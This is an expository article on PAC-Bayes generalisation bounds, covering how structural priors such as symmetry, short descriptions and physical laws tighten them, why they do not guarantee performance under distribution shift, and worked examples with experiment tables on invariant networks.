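# Structural priors in PAC-Bayesian learning and generalisation under distribution shift

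## What a PAC-Bayes bound says

PAC-Bayesian theory is a branch of statistical learning theory that gives upper bounds on how often a model will err on new data, based on how often it errs on its training data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over models, a prior and a posterior. These names come from Bayesian statistics, but the distributions have different roles here. Guedj (2026) traces the field to a 1997 paper by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and to McAllester's theorems of 1998 and 1999 in the lecture *Rethinking Generalisation*.

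PAC-Bayes theory does not prescribe a particular prior. A structural prior favours models with a chosen structural property, such as a symmetry or a short description, and a good choice can tighten the bound considerably. The standard theorem does not establish whether such a prior also helps under distribution shift, because it assumes that the training data and the data encountered in use come from the same distribution.

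### Risk, prior and posterior on a small task

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 labelled emails and 1,000 candidate rules for separating spam from legitimate mail. Each rule is a model. Its loss is 1 when it missorts an email and 0 otherwise, though the theorem below allows any loss between 0 and 1. A rule's risk is its expected loss on an email from a stated distribution, here the one that produced the training emails. With this loss, the risk is the rule's true error rate, which the engineer can't compute because the distribution is unknown. The rule's empirical risk is its average loss on the sample of 10,000 emails, so a rule that missorts 400 of them has an empirical risk of 4%.

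For a single rule picked in advance, the error rate on 10,000 messages is a close estimate of the true error rate. The estimate is less reliable when the engineer tests many rules and picks the one with the fewest errors. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the centre by luck, and that shot will overstate the archer's skill. A low error rate can overstate the chosen rule's accuracy in the same way, so a useful bound has to correct for the selection.

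PAC-Bayes makes the correction using two distributions over the rules. The engineer fixes the prior, P, independently of the sample. The posterior, Q, is any distribution chosen after seeing the sample, and it need not come from Bayes' theorem. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. It is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q, in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

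An even prior gives each of the 1,000 rules a weight of 1/1,000. A posterior that puts all its weight on one rule then has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats. If ten rules do equally well on the sample and the engineer spreads the posterior evenly over them, the divergence falls to ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Seldin interprets the divergence as the amount of selection that the data have driven, which is why not choosing between indistinguishable rules lowers it without worsening the fit. The divergence also depends on the prior. If the prior had given the winning rule a weight of 1/10, putting all the posterior weight on that rule would give a divergence of only 2.3 nats. If the prior had given the rule no weight, the divergence would be infinite. For models with continuous parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, a smooth prior gives any exact setting a probability of zero,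 so the posterior has to cover a region of settings to keep the divergence finite.

### The bound

Write R(Q) and r(Q) for the risk and the empirical risk averaged over models drawn from Q. Take n independent examples from one distribution, a loss between 0 and 1, a prior P fixed independently of the examples, and a failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, for all posteriors Q at once,

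R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ]

The square root is the complexity term. It grows with the distance from prior to posterior and shrinks as the sample grows. The logarithm inside it grows slowly as the confidence level rises, so cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only 4.6 to the sum. The probability is over the draw of the sample. In at most a fraction δ of draws, the engineer gets an unrepresentative set of messages and the inequality may fail.

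The theorem is usable because it holds for all posteriors at once. The engineer may look at the data, try any number of posteriors and keep the one with the smallest right-hand side, and the guarantee still holds. Older bounds, such as those Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed, penalise the richness of the whole class of models before any data arrive. Seldin compares them to a buffet where guests pay at the entrance, and a PAC-Bayes bound to a restaurant that bills guests for the dishes they took.

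McAllester's original theorem had the same form with larger constants. The term ln(2√n/δ) comes from *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013), which had circulated since 2004. The paper replaced a ln(2n) in earlier versions of the bound. At n = 10,000, this change lowers the failure probability of the same bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000, though Maurer calls the gain unspectacular. Other forms include Catoni's bound, which has an adjustable parameter in place of the square root.

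With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 8.3, and the complexity term is as follows.

| KL divergence (nats) | Complexity term | Limit on risk if empirical risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.026 | 4.6% |
| 50 | 0.054 | 7.4% |
| 500 | 0.16 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 52% |

Even if the posterior were identical to the prior, the bound would add 0.020, the ordinary uncertainty in estimating an error rate from 10,000 examples. With a divergence of 5,000 nats, the bound would be so loose that random guessing would satisfy it on a two-class task. More data tighten the bound, but slowly. The engineer would need about 87,000 examples to bring the term for 500 nats down to 0.054.

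A bound is vacuous when it is no better than what holds for any model. No error rate exceeds 100%, so a limit of 100% or more carries no information. In the table's setting this happens at just under 20,000 nats even with no training errors. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works two examples with a closely related formula. For 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best empirical risk of 0.26, the limit is 0.322, which is useful. For a small network with 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1, an even prior and 10,000 examples, the formula gives about 5.9, even though the network may fit the training data perfectly. (The tutorial prints 13.58, apparently a slip in the arithmetic; both figures are vacuous.)

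For this reason, PAC-Bayes bounds for large networks were uninformative for a long time. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained informative bounds of 16–22% on the error of networks with far more parameters than training examples, on a two-class version of the MNIST handwritten digits. These bounds were still several times too high, since held-out data bounded the same networks' error at about 3%.

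### Why it holds

The proof has three steps, and two of the theorem's conditions enter in the first.

That step is concentration for a fixed prior. Take one model h, chosen without reference to the sample. Its empirical risk r(h) is an average of n independent losses, each with mean R(h), so it usually lands close to R(h). The proof measures the gap by

kl(r‖R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)),

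the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities r and R. Maurer proved that, for n of 8 or more, the average of exp(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) over all possible samples is at most 2√n. The same limit applies to every model, so it also applies to an average over models drawn from P. Call this average Z. It depends on the sample, and its mean over samples is at most 2√n.

The next step is the change of measure from prior to posterior. For any function f of the model and any distribution Q, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. With f = n·kl, that logarithm is ln Z. The inequality holds with certainty, and Z is the same for every Q, so the engineer may choose Q after seeing the data.

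Markov's inequality finishes the argument. A non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, so Z stays below 2√n/δ except in a fraction δ of samples. Putting the pieces together, and using the convexity of kl to move the average over models inside it, gives

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

Pinsker's inequality, kl(r‖R) ≥ 2(R − r)², turns this into the square-root form, which is convenient but sometimes much looser. With no training errors, a KL divergence of 50 nats, and the same n and δ as before, the square-root form limits the risk to 5.4%, while the kl form limits it to about 0.6%. According to Maurer, the loosest step in the proof of the kl form is Markov's inequality.

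The condition on the prior is needed because the proof swaps the order of two averages, one over samples and one over models drawn from P. The swap is valid only if P does not depend on the sample. Suppose the engineer finds the rule with the fewest training errors, then puts all the weight of both her prior and her posterior on it. The divergence is zero, so the formula gives the same bound as if she had chosen the rule before seeing the data, even though she selected it from a thousand candidates. With enough candidates, that bound is false.

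*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) shows that the usual proofs need a fixed prior, a bounded loss and independent, identically distributed data only to bound the mean of Z. The prior may therefore depend on the sample if that mean can be bounded in another way. It is simpler to fit the prior on one part of the data and compute the PAC-Bayes bound on the rest.

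The other condition, expressed by "each with mean R(h)", is that the expected loss on a training example equals the expected loss on future data. This is true only if both come from the same distribution. Alquier notes that the training examples may come from several distributions, provided they are independent, but R is then the average risk over those distributions, so future data would have to match that mixture.

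### A reference, and an average

In Bayesian statistics a prior expresses what the analyst finds plausible, and a wrong prior can lead to wrong conclusions. The proof of a PAC-Bayes bound does not require the prior to be plausible. Seldin calls the prior an "auxiliary construction" for deriving the bound, and *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (2024) describes it as a reference for the statement about generalisation. Rivasplata and colleagues add that the learning algorithm may or may not use it. An engineer who puts nearly all the prior weight on absurd rules still gets a true inequality, but the divergence is large and the bound is probably vacuous. A poor prior loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, so one can choose a prior for its structure without first arguing that the world shares that structure.

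The left-hand side of the bound, R(Q), is the average risk of a randomised model that draws a fresh rule from the posterior for every message. This average can be low even when some of the rules are bad. Suppose the posterior puts 95% of its weight on a rule that errs 1% of the time and 5% on a rule that errs 60% of the time. The average risk is just under 4%, so a limit of 5% would be correct, yet one draw in twenty yields the second rule. The risk of each rule is itself an average over messages, so a filter with a risk of 4% may fail on every message of a kind that makes up 2% of the mail.

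A PAC-Bayes bound usually covers the average risk over the posterior, but people usually deploy one fixed model. Several results narrow this gap. Alquier gives a bound for a single draw from the posterior, which replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior at the drawn model. It holds with high probability over both the sample and the draw. When the loss is convex, averaging the models' outputs gives a predictor whose risk is no higher than the models' average risk. The guarantee is weaker for a majority vote on a two-class task, because the vote can be wrong only where at least half the posterior weight is wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the average. None of these is a worst-case guarantee. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds apply to a network whose weights vary at random from one prediction to the next, and they left a tighter bound for the unperturbed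 network as an open problem.

### When the data change

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution, which produces the training data, and the deployment distribution, which produces the data the model is used on. Under shift, the PAC-Bayes inequality remains true, but it bounds risk on the training distribution, when the risk that matters is on the deployment distribution. Deployment can itself cause the shift. In Seldin's example, a model predicts congestion on a network link, and once operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, the predictions no longer hold.

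Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by which part of the relation between input x and label y changes. In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark, low-contrast images become common after being rare in training, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

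In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. If a spam filter misses 10% of spam and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, its risk is 2.8% when a fifth of the mail is spam, as in training. If a spam campaign raises that share to three fifths, the filter's error rate rises to 6.4%. A PAC-Bayes bound of 5%, correct for the training distribution, would then be lower than the actual error rate. Some papers, including *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), call this "prior probability shift", where "prior" means the frequency of a label, not a PAC-Bayes prior.

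Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, a company might decide that marketing newsletters, which its staff used to accept, now count as spam. The same messages arrive in the same proportions, but the correct label for some of them has changed. Data from before the decision would not reveal this change, however much there was.

Covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that they do not suffice for common tasks. Real shifts often mix the types. For instance, spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter, which can change the wording of spam, its share of the mail and the meaning of a given phrase at once. A bound on risk under the deployment distribution needs either a further assumption or a further term. A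 common form, which *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) follows, adds a measure of the shift to the error on the training distribution.

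## What makes a prior structural

A PAC-Bayes prior need not be plausible, so an engineer may choose one purely for its structure. Researchers have not settled what counts as structure, though. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) uses "structured prior" for a hierarchy of Gaussians in which the parameters of many actions depend on one hidden variable. *A PAC-Bayesian View of Generalisation for Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (Nguyen, Habrard and Guedj, 2026) uses the same phrase for priors that encode physical knowledge. *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) uses "linear differential priors" to mean a penalty added to the empirical risk.

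A workable definition is that a structural prior assigns probability to models based on a property of their form or function, such as symmetry or description length, rather than their fit to labelled data. A model's form is how it is written down, for example how many of its weights are zero. Its function is which output it gives for each input. Models that differ in form may have the same function, as when two networks with different weights give the same output for every input.

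### The main kinds

Symmetry is a property of the function a model computes. When the input to an equivariant model is transformed, the output transforms correspondingly, so shifting a photograph also shifts the model's outline of a pedestrian. An invariant model's output stays the same when the input is transformed. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) places all of the prior's probability on equivariant functions, which can lower the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior.

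Several other structural priors concern the form of the model. A description-length prior assigns lower probability to models that take more bits to write down. Sparsity priors favour models with few active parts, and low-rank priors favour weight matrices that factor into two thin ones. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 takes at most 20,000 numbers to specify instead of a million.

Causal priors favour models that split a system into separate mechanisms, with each variable depending only on its direct causes. *Learning Latent Graph Geometry via Fixed-Point Schrödinger-Type Activation* (2025) builds such a prior from a code length for causal graphs, which adds the length needed to list the links to a term for the number of ways to direct them. Ten variables have 45 possible links. By the paper's formula, listing 9 of them takes about 23 nats and listing 30 takes about 42, excluding the term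 for direction.

Physical laws supply another kind of structure. *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (2025) lists differential equations, conservation laws and symmetries as structures that a model can exploit, so this kind overlaps with the first. Nguyen and colleagues trained neural networks to solve equations such as the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string. Their loss adds the error on measurements to physics terms, which penalise violations of the equation and its starting and boundary conditions. They centred a Gaussian prior on weights trained on the physics terms alone. On the wave equation with 30,000 measurements, the total test risk was 0.42 and the bound was 0.68. With 300 measurements the bound rose only to 0.70, though on two other equations it reached about ten times the test risk. The measurement error on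 the wave equation was around 0.0001, so nearly all of the 0.42 came from the physics terms, and a bound of 0.68 on the total gives little information about how well the network predicts measurements.

### A prior over formulas

Composition from parts is easiest to see in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits the data. Kocabay, Akkuş and Yalçın (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery*, represent a formula as a tree. The inner nodes are operators such as addition, multiplication, sine and the exponential, and the leaves are straight-line functions of the input with adjustable slopes and intercepts. Their example of a prior gives a tree shape T a weight

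π(T) ∝ exp(−code(T)),

where code(T) is the length of its description. A Gaussian, cut off at a fixed size, covers the leaf weights.

The choice of code is open. A simple code picks each node in turn from a list of six types (add, multiply, sine, cosine, exponential, leaf), which takes ln 6, or about 1.8 nats, per node. The formula sin(wx + b) has two nodes, a sine and a leaf, and takes 3.6 nats. A damped oscillation plus a trend, exp(−(ax + b))·sin(wx + c) + (dx + e), has seven nodes and takes 12.5 nats. The five extra nodes divide the prior weight by 6⁵, or about 7,800.

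If the posterior puts all its probability on trees of one shape, its KL divergence is at most this code length plus the divergence of the leaf weights. Excluding the leaf weights' divergence, for a loss between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, going from the short formula to the long one raises the complexity term from 0.30 to 0.43 with 50 examples, but only from 0.034 to 0.045 with 5,000. The preference for short formulas therefore matters most when data are scarce.

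Kocabay and colleagues only sketch this prior. Their main theorem bounds the gap between training and test error in terms of the tree's depth and the steepness of its operators, and their 400 training runs test that theorem. In those runs, the true formula always belonged to the model class and the distribution did not shift. They list trusting compact formulas under distribution shift as a risk.

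### Gaussians, restrictions and regularisers

The usual prior on a neural network's weights is an isotropic Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and gives each the same variance. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) calls it the de facto standard, and *Graph Your Own Prompt* (2025) calls it "structure-agnostic". But even this prior makes some functions more likely than others, because a prior over weights induces a prior over functions, as Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

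Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial. A prior with equal variances on all the coefficients produces mostly wiggly curves. If the variance shrinks as the order rises, the prior favours smooth, low-order curves but still allows wiggly ones. Both priors are Gaussian, but only the second encodes a chosen property and is therefore structural by the definition above.

A data-dependent prior differs in its source of information: it favours models because they already predict held-back labelled data well.

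A hard restriction of the model class is the limiting case of a structural prior, where the prior puts no weight outside the class. Suppose ten of the 1,000 spam rules from the earlier example ignore word order, and the engineer favours rules with that property. The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, for a posterior that puts all its weight on one rule.

| Prior | Chosen rule ignores word order | Chosen rule uses word order |
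|---|---|---|
| Even over all 1,000 rules | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 90% of the weight on the ten | 2.4 | 9.2 |
| All of the weight on the ten | 2.3 | infinite |

Keeping a tenth of the prior's weight for the other rules adds only 0.1 nats to the divergence when the favoured property suits the data, and keeps the divergence finite when it doesn't. The middle row also illustrates that a prior favouring the wrong functions gives a worse bound than a uniform one, a point made in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023).

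In *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) apply the same idea to neural networks. They write each weight matrix as a sum A + B, where A obeys a symmetry exactly and B is unrestricted, and give each part a Gaussian prior. The sum has variance σₐ² + σ_b² in directions that respect the symmetry and only σ_b² in directions that break it. As σ_b goes to zero, the soft preference for symmetry becomes a hard restriction. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes the same change in terms of a penalty on the output of the unrestricted part.

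That penalty is a regulariser, a term added to the training objective, and regularisers and priors are mathematically nearly the same. The negative logarithm of a prior density gives a penalty. For example, *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) writes out the squared-weight penalty that follows from Finzi and colleagues' Gaussians. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (Viallard, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that any positive density can be written as exp(−μ), where μ can be treated as an objective to minimise. To serve as a PAC-Bayes prior, the density must also have a finite integral and be independent of the sample.

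A regulariser changes which model training finds, whereas a PAC-Bayes prior enters the bound whether or not training uses it. An engineer could train a network with no symmetry penalty and then compute its bound with a prior that favours symmetry. If the network happened to be nearly symmetric, the bound might tighten, but the network's predictions would not change, including those on inputs unlike the training data. A structural preference can improve those predictions only if it also enters training, through a regulariser, the architecture or the choice of posterior.

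### Three hard cases

Pretrained weights often serve as the centre of a Gaussian prior. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) sets the prior's mean to the initial model and the posterior's mean to the trained one. If the two Gaussians have equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice that variance. When the initial weights come from training on another labelled task, the prior is valid, but it is not structural because it favours models close to one that fitted labels.

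Nguyen and colleagues' prior is harder to classify, because its centre comes from the physics terms alone. It qualifies as structural, but closeness in weight space is only a rough proxy for satisfying an equation. When they sampled networks at a distance of 1 from a well-trained one, some gradients of the loss with respect to the input already exceeded 10⁸.

A prior shaped by unlabelled inputs, such as one built from their covariance, also counts as structural if it weights models by how they behave on those inputs. The usual proof requires these inputs to be separate from the training sample, because that sample includes inputs as well as labels. Nguyen and colleagues used separate physics points for the prior and the posterior.

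The third case is a convolutional network, which slides one small filter across an image, with an ordinary Gaussian prior on its weights. A fully connected layer, which links every input pixel to every output pixel, needs about a million weights to map a 32 × 32 single-channel image to another of the same size, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution needs nine. Finzi and colleagues treat the convolution as a special case of the fully connected layer. The prior is strongly structural relative to all fully connected layers, because it puts all its probability on a nine-dimensional subspace, but it is generic relative to other convolutions.

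Researchers disagree about whether a network's architecture provides enough structure without a structured prior over its weights. *Structured Weight Priors for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Wenzel and colleagues prioritised finding better weight priors after Bayesian networks performed poorly, while Wilson and Izmailov argued that the architecture may be enough. Fortuin and colleagues later found strong spatial correlations in the weights of trained convolutional networks, and priors with such correlations could improve image classification. This suggests that the architecture doesn't capture all the useful structure.

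### Renaming the parameters gains nothing

The KL divergence between the posterior Q and the prior P is the same whether the engineer describes the convolution by nine numbers or by a matrix of a million entries. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note that the divergence does not change when prior and posterior undergo the same invertible transformation. The divergence is an average of ln(Q/P), and a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

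If a single weight has a Gaussian prior centred on 0 and a Gaussian posterior centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence between them is 4.5 nats. In units a tenth of the size, the posterior's centre is 30 and both standard deviations are 10, but the divergence is still 4.5 nats. Changing coordinates and then putting a new standard Gaussian prior on them may well change the divergence, but only because this prior is different from the original.

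The result also covers transformations that alter what the models do. Suppose she reverses every spam rule's verdict on messages with an even number of characters and gives each altered rule the prior and posterior weights of the original. The complexity term does not change, and only the empirical risk shows that a good rule has become a bad one. The complexity term does not itself favour models that are symmetric, short or consistent with physical law. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) finds that the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes risk, so structure helps only by moving prior weight onto models with low risk.

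### The No Free Lunch argument

Which structure does that depends on the task, and "No Free Lunch" theorems show that data alone cannot determine it. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that needs only counting. Consider functions from the integers 0 to 18 to the same 19 integers. Suppose we observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and have to guess f(0). The other 16 inputs can each take any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the observations, about 288 quintillion. Each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them. If the prior is uniform over all functions, Bayes' rule gives a uniform posterior over those that fit, and the guess for f(0) is no better than chance. Further observations would rule out more functions but leave all 19 outputs equally likely at every untested input.

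Most people would guess f(x) = x, but f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, also fits all three observations and gives f(0) = 9. A PAC-Bayes bound need not penalise the second function for its contrived, more complex form. The first function belongs to the class a₁x + a₀ and the second to x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and each class has 361 members. With a uniform prior on its own class, each function has a divergence of ln 361, or 5.9 nats, and therefore the same bound. The second bound is as valid as the first, provided someone picked the class before seeing the data.

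The two functions agree only at 4, 8 and 11. If the training distribution produces only those three inputs, both functions have zero risk and no amount of training data can distinguish them. On any other input, at least one of them is wrong. A learner choosing between them for deployment must therefore rely on a preference that does not come from the training data.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning from past experience which kinds of function tend to turn up does not avoid the difficulty, because the same count applies to sequences of problems. If every sequence is equally likely, the problems already solved carry no information about the next. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each born to compute some fixed function, in which only those that answer correctly survive each day. If the first generation is an even sample of all functions, the creatures that survive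 three days do no better than chance on the fourth day's new input. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) describes how a learner can acquire a bias from many tasks, but it assumes that the bias should suit a whole environment of related tasks. It also treats the process as ordinary learning with a richer hypothesis space, so some initial bias remains.

### A bet on the environment

Every structural prior departs from the uniform prior over functions, and so assumes something about the environment. Real environments plainly don't make all functions equally likely, but any particular assumption about them may be wrong. On the training distribution, a wrong assumption does little harm beyond loosening the bound, as long as training doesn't force the structure on the model. Under distribution shift, the model may also be wrong on new inputs while its bound on risk under the training distribution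 stays tight.

The best basis for a structural prior is knowledge of the process that produces the data. Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, prove that physical knowledge speeds up learning when it is aligned with the truth. For the prior to help under distribution shift, the structure must also hold in deployment. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a pendulum whose rotational symmetry breaks when the wind blows. Training data from a calm room would not reveal this.

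Assuming a structure is also more reasonable if a wrong assumption does little harm. Finzi and colleagues tested their soft prior on simulated mechanical systems. It matched the strictly symmetric network when the symmetry was exact and the unrestricted network when the symmetry was wrong. When the symmetry was only approximate, it beat both. In these tests, however, the training data could correct the prior. Without such data, a soft preference may determine the prediction as completely as a hard one.

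Any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, because some code gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours. An appeal to simplicity therefore supports a prior less than it seems to. Ebtekar and colleagues, who make this point, propose a version of Solomonoff induction that favours programs that are short given all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do much better only if it already contains information about the data to come. This makes their method a reasonable choice compared with others available to the learner, though it doesn't guarantee that the method will predict well in the learner's environment.

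Image classifiers often tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background, a spurious feature that fails when the setting changes. If even an ideal learner made the same mistake from the same photographs, a better algorithm would not help. Someone would have to supply photographs with other backgrounds or a prior that discounts the background, and the reason for choosing that prior would have to come from outside the training set.

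## Priors built on symmetry

An engineer can often justify a symmetry without looking at the training set. For example, an engineer building an image classifier usually knows before collecting any photographs whether rotating an image changes its correct label. In simple cases, we can calculate how much this knowledge tightens a PAC-Bayes bound by counting.

Suppose a task has two labels and 1,000 possible inputs, which fall into 250 sets of four equivalent inputs, such as one picture in four orientations. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the inputs. If the prior is uniform over all of them, a posterior that puts all its mass on one labelling has a KL divergence of 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats. Only 2²⁵⁰ labellings are invariant, meaning that they give all four members of each set the same label. If the prior is uniform over these, the divergence for an invariant labelling is 173 nats. For 10,000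 examples and δ = 0.05, the complexity term falls from about 0.19 to 0.095. It roughly halves when the divergence falls by a factor of four because the divergence is under a square root in the bound.

In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) work through a similar case in which the saving can be much larger. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the label depends only on the number of ones, not their order. There are 1,024 strings of ten digits but only 11 possible counts. The posterior is uniform over all functions that agree with the sample. Its divergence from the prior is ln 2 for every distinct string in the sample, up to 710 nats, but if the prior includes the symmetry, it is ln 2 for every distinct count, up to 7.6 nats.

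### Averaging over a group

Neural networks have continuous parameters, so nobody can count them, and most are not exactly invariant. Averaging gives a more general argument. In mathematics, a group is a set of transformations that contains the combination of any two members and the reverse of each. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group produces, such as the four orientations of a picture. Lyle and colleagues turn any model f into an invariant one, f°, by averaging its output over the group:

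f°(x) = average of f(gx) over all transformations g.

Many different models have the same average, so averaging discards information. Applying it to every model drawn from the prior P and the posterior Q gives two new distributions, P° and Q°. Lyle and colleagues prove that

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q°‖P°) + Δ, where Δ = average over f from Q of ln( q(f) / q°(f°) ).

Here q is the ratio of posterior to prior density at a model, and q° is the same ratio after averaging. The gap Δ is never negative, so averaging cannot raise the divergence. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same operation to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart.

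The equation follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. A model determines its average, so the divergence between posterior and prior is the same for the model alone as for the model and its average together. The chain rule splits the latter into the divergence between the posterior and prior distributions of the average, and the expected divergence between their conditional distributions of the model given its average. The second term is Δ, which is zero only if the posterior reweights all models with the same average by the same factor.

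Beck and Ochs, in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, give an example with linear models w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a group that swaps the two inputs. The prior is a Gaussian with unit variance centred on weights (0, 0), and the posterior is the same Gaussian centred on (1, 0), so the divergence is 1/2 nat. Averaging replaces both weights by their mean, which moves the posterior's centre to (1/2, 1/2) and reduces the divergence to 1/4. The other quarter of a nat came from the difference between the weights, which is always zero in a symmetric model.

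The reduction in KL divergence grows with the number of directions the symmetry removes. Lyle and colleagues consider a linear model with k inputs whose order is irrelevant, where averaging over orderings reduces the k weights to one. If the posterior's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's, the narrowing alone adds 1.8 nats per weight to the KL divergence. With 100 inputs, averaging cuts this contribution from 181 nats to 1.8.

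When Lyle and colleagues wrote, no one could compute KL(Q°‖P°) exactly for neural networks, and they left the problem open. Their experiment instead compared networks with different amounts of symmetry built into the architecture. It used ModelNet10, a collection of household objects in ten classes, with each object stored as a list of points in space. The order of the points carries no information about the object.

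| Network | Training error | Test error | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.2% | 65% | 24,957 | 1.75 |
| Invariant to reordering within eight parts | 17.2% | 24.8% | 1,992 | 0.67 |
| Invariant to all reordering | 24% | 24.5% | 944 | 0.533 |

The fully connected network fitted the training data almost perfectly but failed on new objects, and its bound is vacuous. The order of the bounds agrees with the theory, but the comparison doesn't isolate symmetry because the more invariant networks also had fewer parameters, which could account for part of the fall in divergence.

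### When no uniform average exists

Lyle and colleagues give every transformation equal weight. This requires a compact group, such as the rotations, where angles wrap around after a full turn. Translations along a line extend without limit, so they are not compact and have no uniform probability distribution. The paper's results on risk also assume that all transformed versions of an input are equally common in the data. Photographs violate this assumption because upright cups, for example, appear in them more often than upside-down ones.

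Beck and Ochs remove both restrictions. They choose one representative from each orbit, such as the upright version of a picture, and describe every input as a representative plus the transformation that produces the input from it. They then average over transformations, weighting each by how often it occurs in the data. If the output should turn with the input, as an outline does, they undo the transformation on each output before averaging, then apply the input's own transformation to the average. The divergence still cannot increase, by the same argument as before.

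The weights used to average a model's outputs over orientations affect its risk. Suppose a picture appears upright 97% of the time and in each of three other orientations 1% of the time, and the correct output is always 1. A model that outputs 1 for the upright picture and 0 for the others has a mean squared error of 0.03. Averaging its outputs uniformly over the four orientations gives 0.25 everywhere and raises the error to 0.56. Weighting each orientation by its frequency in the data gives 0.97 everywhere and lowers the error to 0.0009. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) proves that uniform averaging of a linear model can raise its risk without limit when the orientations are unevenly distributed.

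With weights taken from the data, Beck and Ochs prove that the averaged model's risk is never higher than the original's, under these assumptions:

- The label is f\*(X, Ξ), where X is the input, Ξ is noise independent of it, and f\* is equivariant in X.
- Only the identity, the transformation that does nothing, leaves any input unchanged.
- The loss is convex in the prediction, and it does not change when the same transformation acts on both prediction and label.

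The usual classification loss is not convex, so averaging can increase it. For example, suppose the correct label is 1 and a classifier answers 1 whenever its score exceeds 0.5. If it scores 90% of the versions of an input at 0.51 and the other 10% at 0, it errs 10% of the time. The average score is 0.459, so the averaged classifier is wrong on every version. Lyle and colleagues also constructed a case in which averaging does harm.

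### The size of the gain in experiments

Beck and Ochs compared ordinary networks with equivariant ones on image, shape and particle-physics data. They transformed the data themselves, and for rotations they drew the angles from only part of the possible range so that the data would not be symmetric. The image networks had matching layers and similar numbers of parameters. The prior and posterior were both Gaussians over the weights, and training minimised a differentiable version of McAllester's bound. The table gives the results for the equivariant models, with the reduction relative to the ordinary network in brackets.

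| Data | Symmetry | KL divergence | Bound | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | rotation | 31.5 (14.5%) | 0.463 (30.6%) | 0.383 (34.8%) |
| MNIST | rotation | 7,804 (23.3%) | 0.505 (10.5%) | 0.219 (5.3%) |
| MNIST | rotation and translation | 7,410 (18.3%) | 0.537 (10.6%) | 0.248 (15.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation | 3,304 (37.7%) | 0.958 (10.4%) | 0.723 (5.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | rotation and translation | 8,923 (26.4%) | 1.332 (22.6%) | 0.945 (1.5%) |
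| ModelNet | rotation in space | 25.2 (89.2%) | 0.938 (10.9%) | 0.868 (2.0%) |
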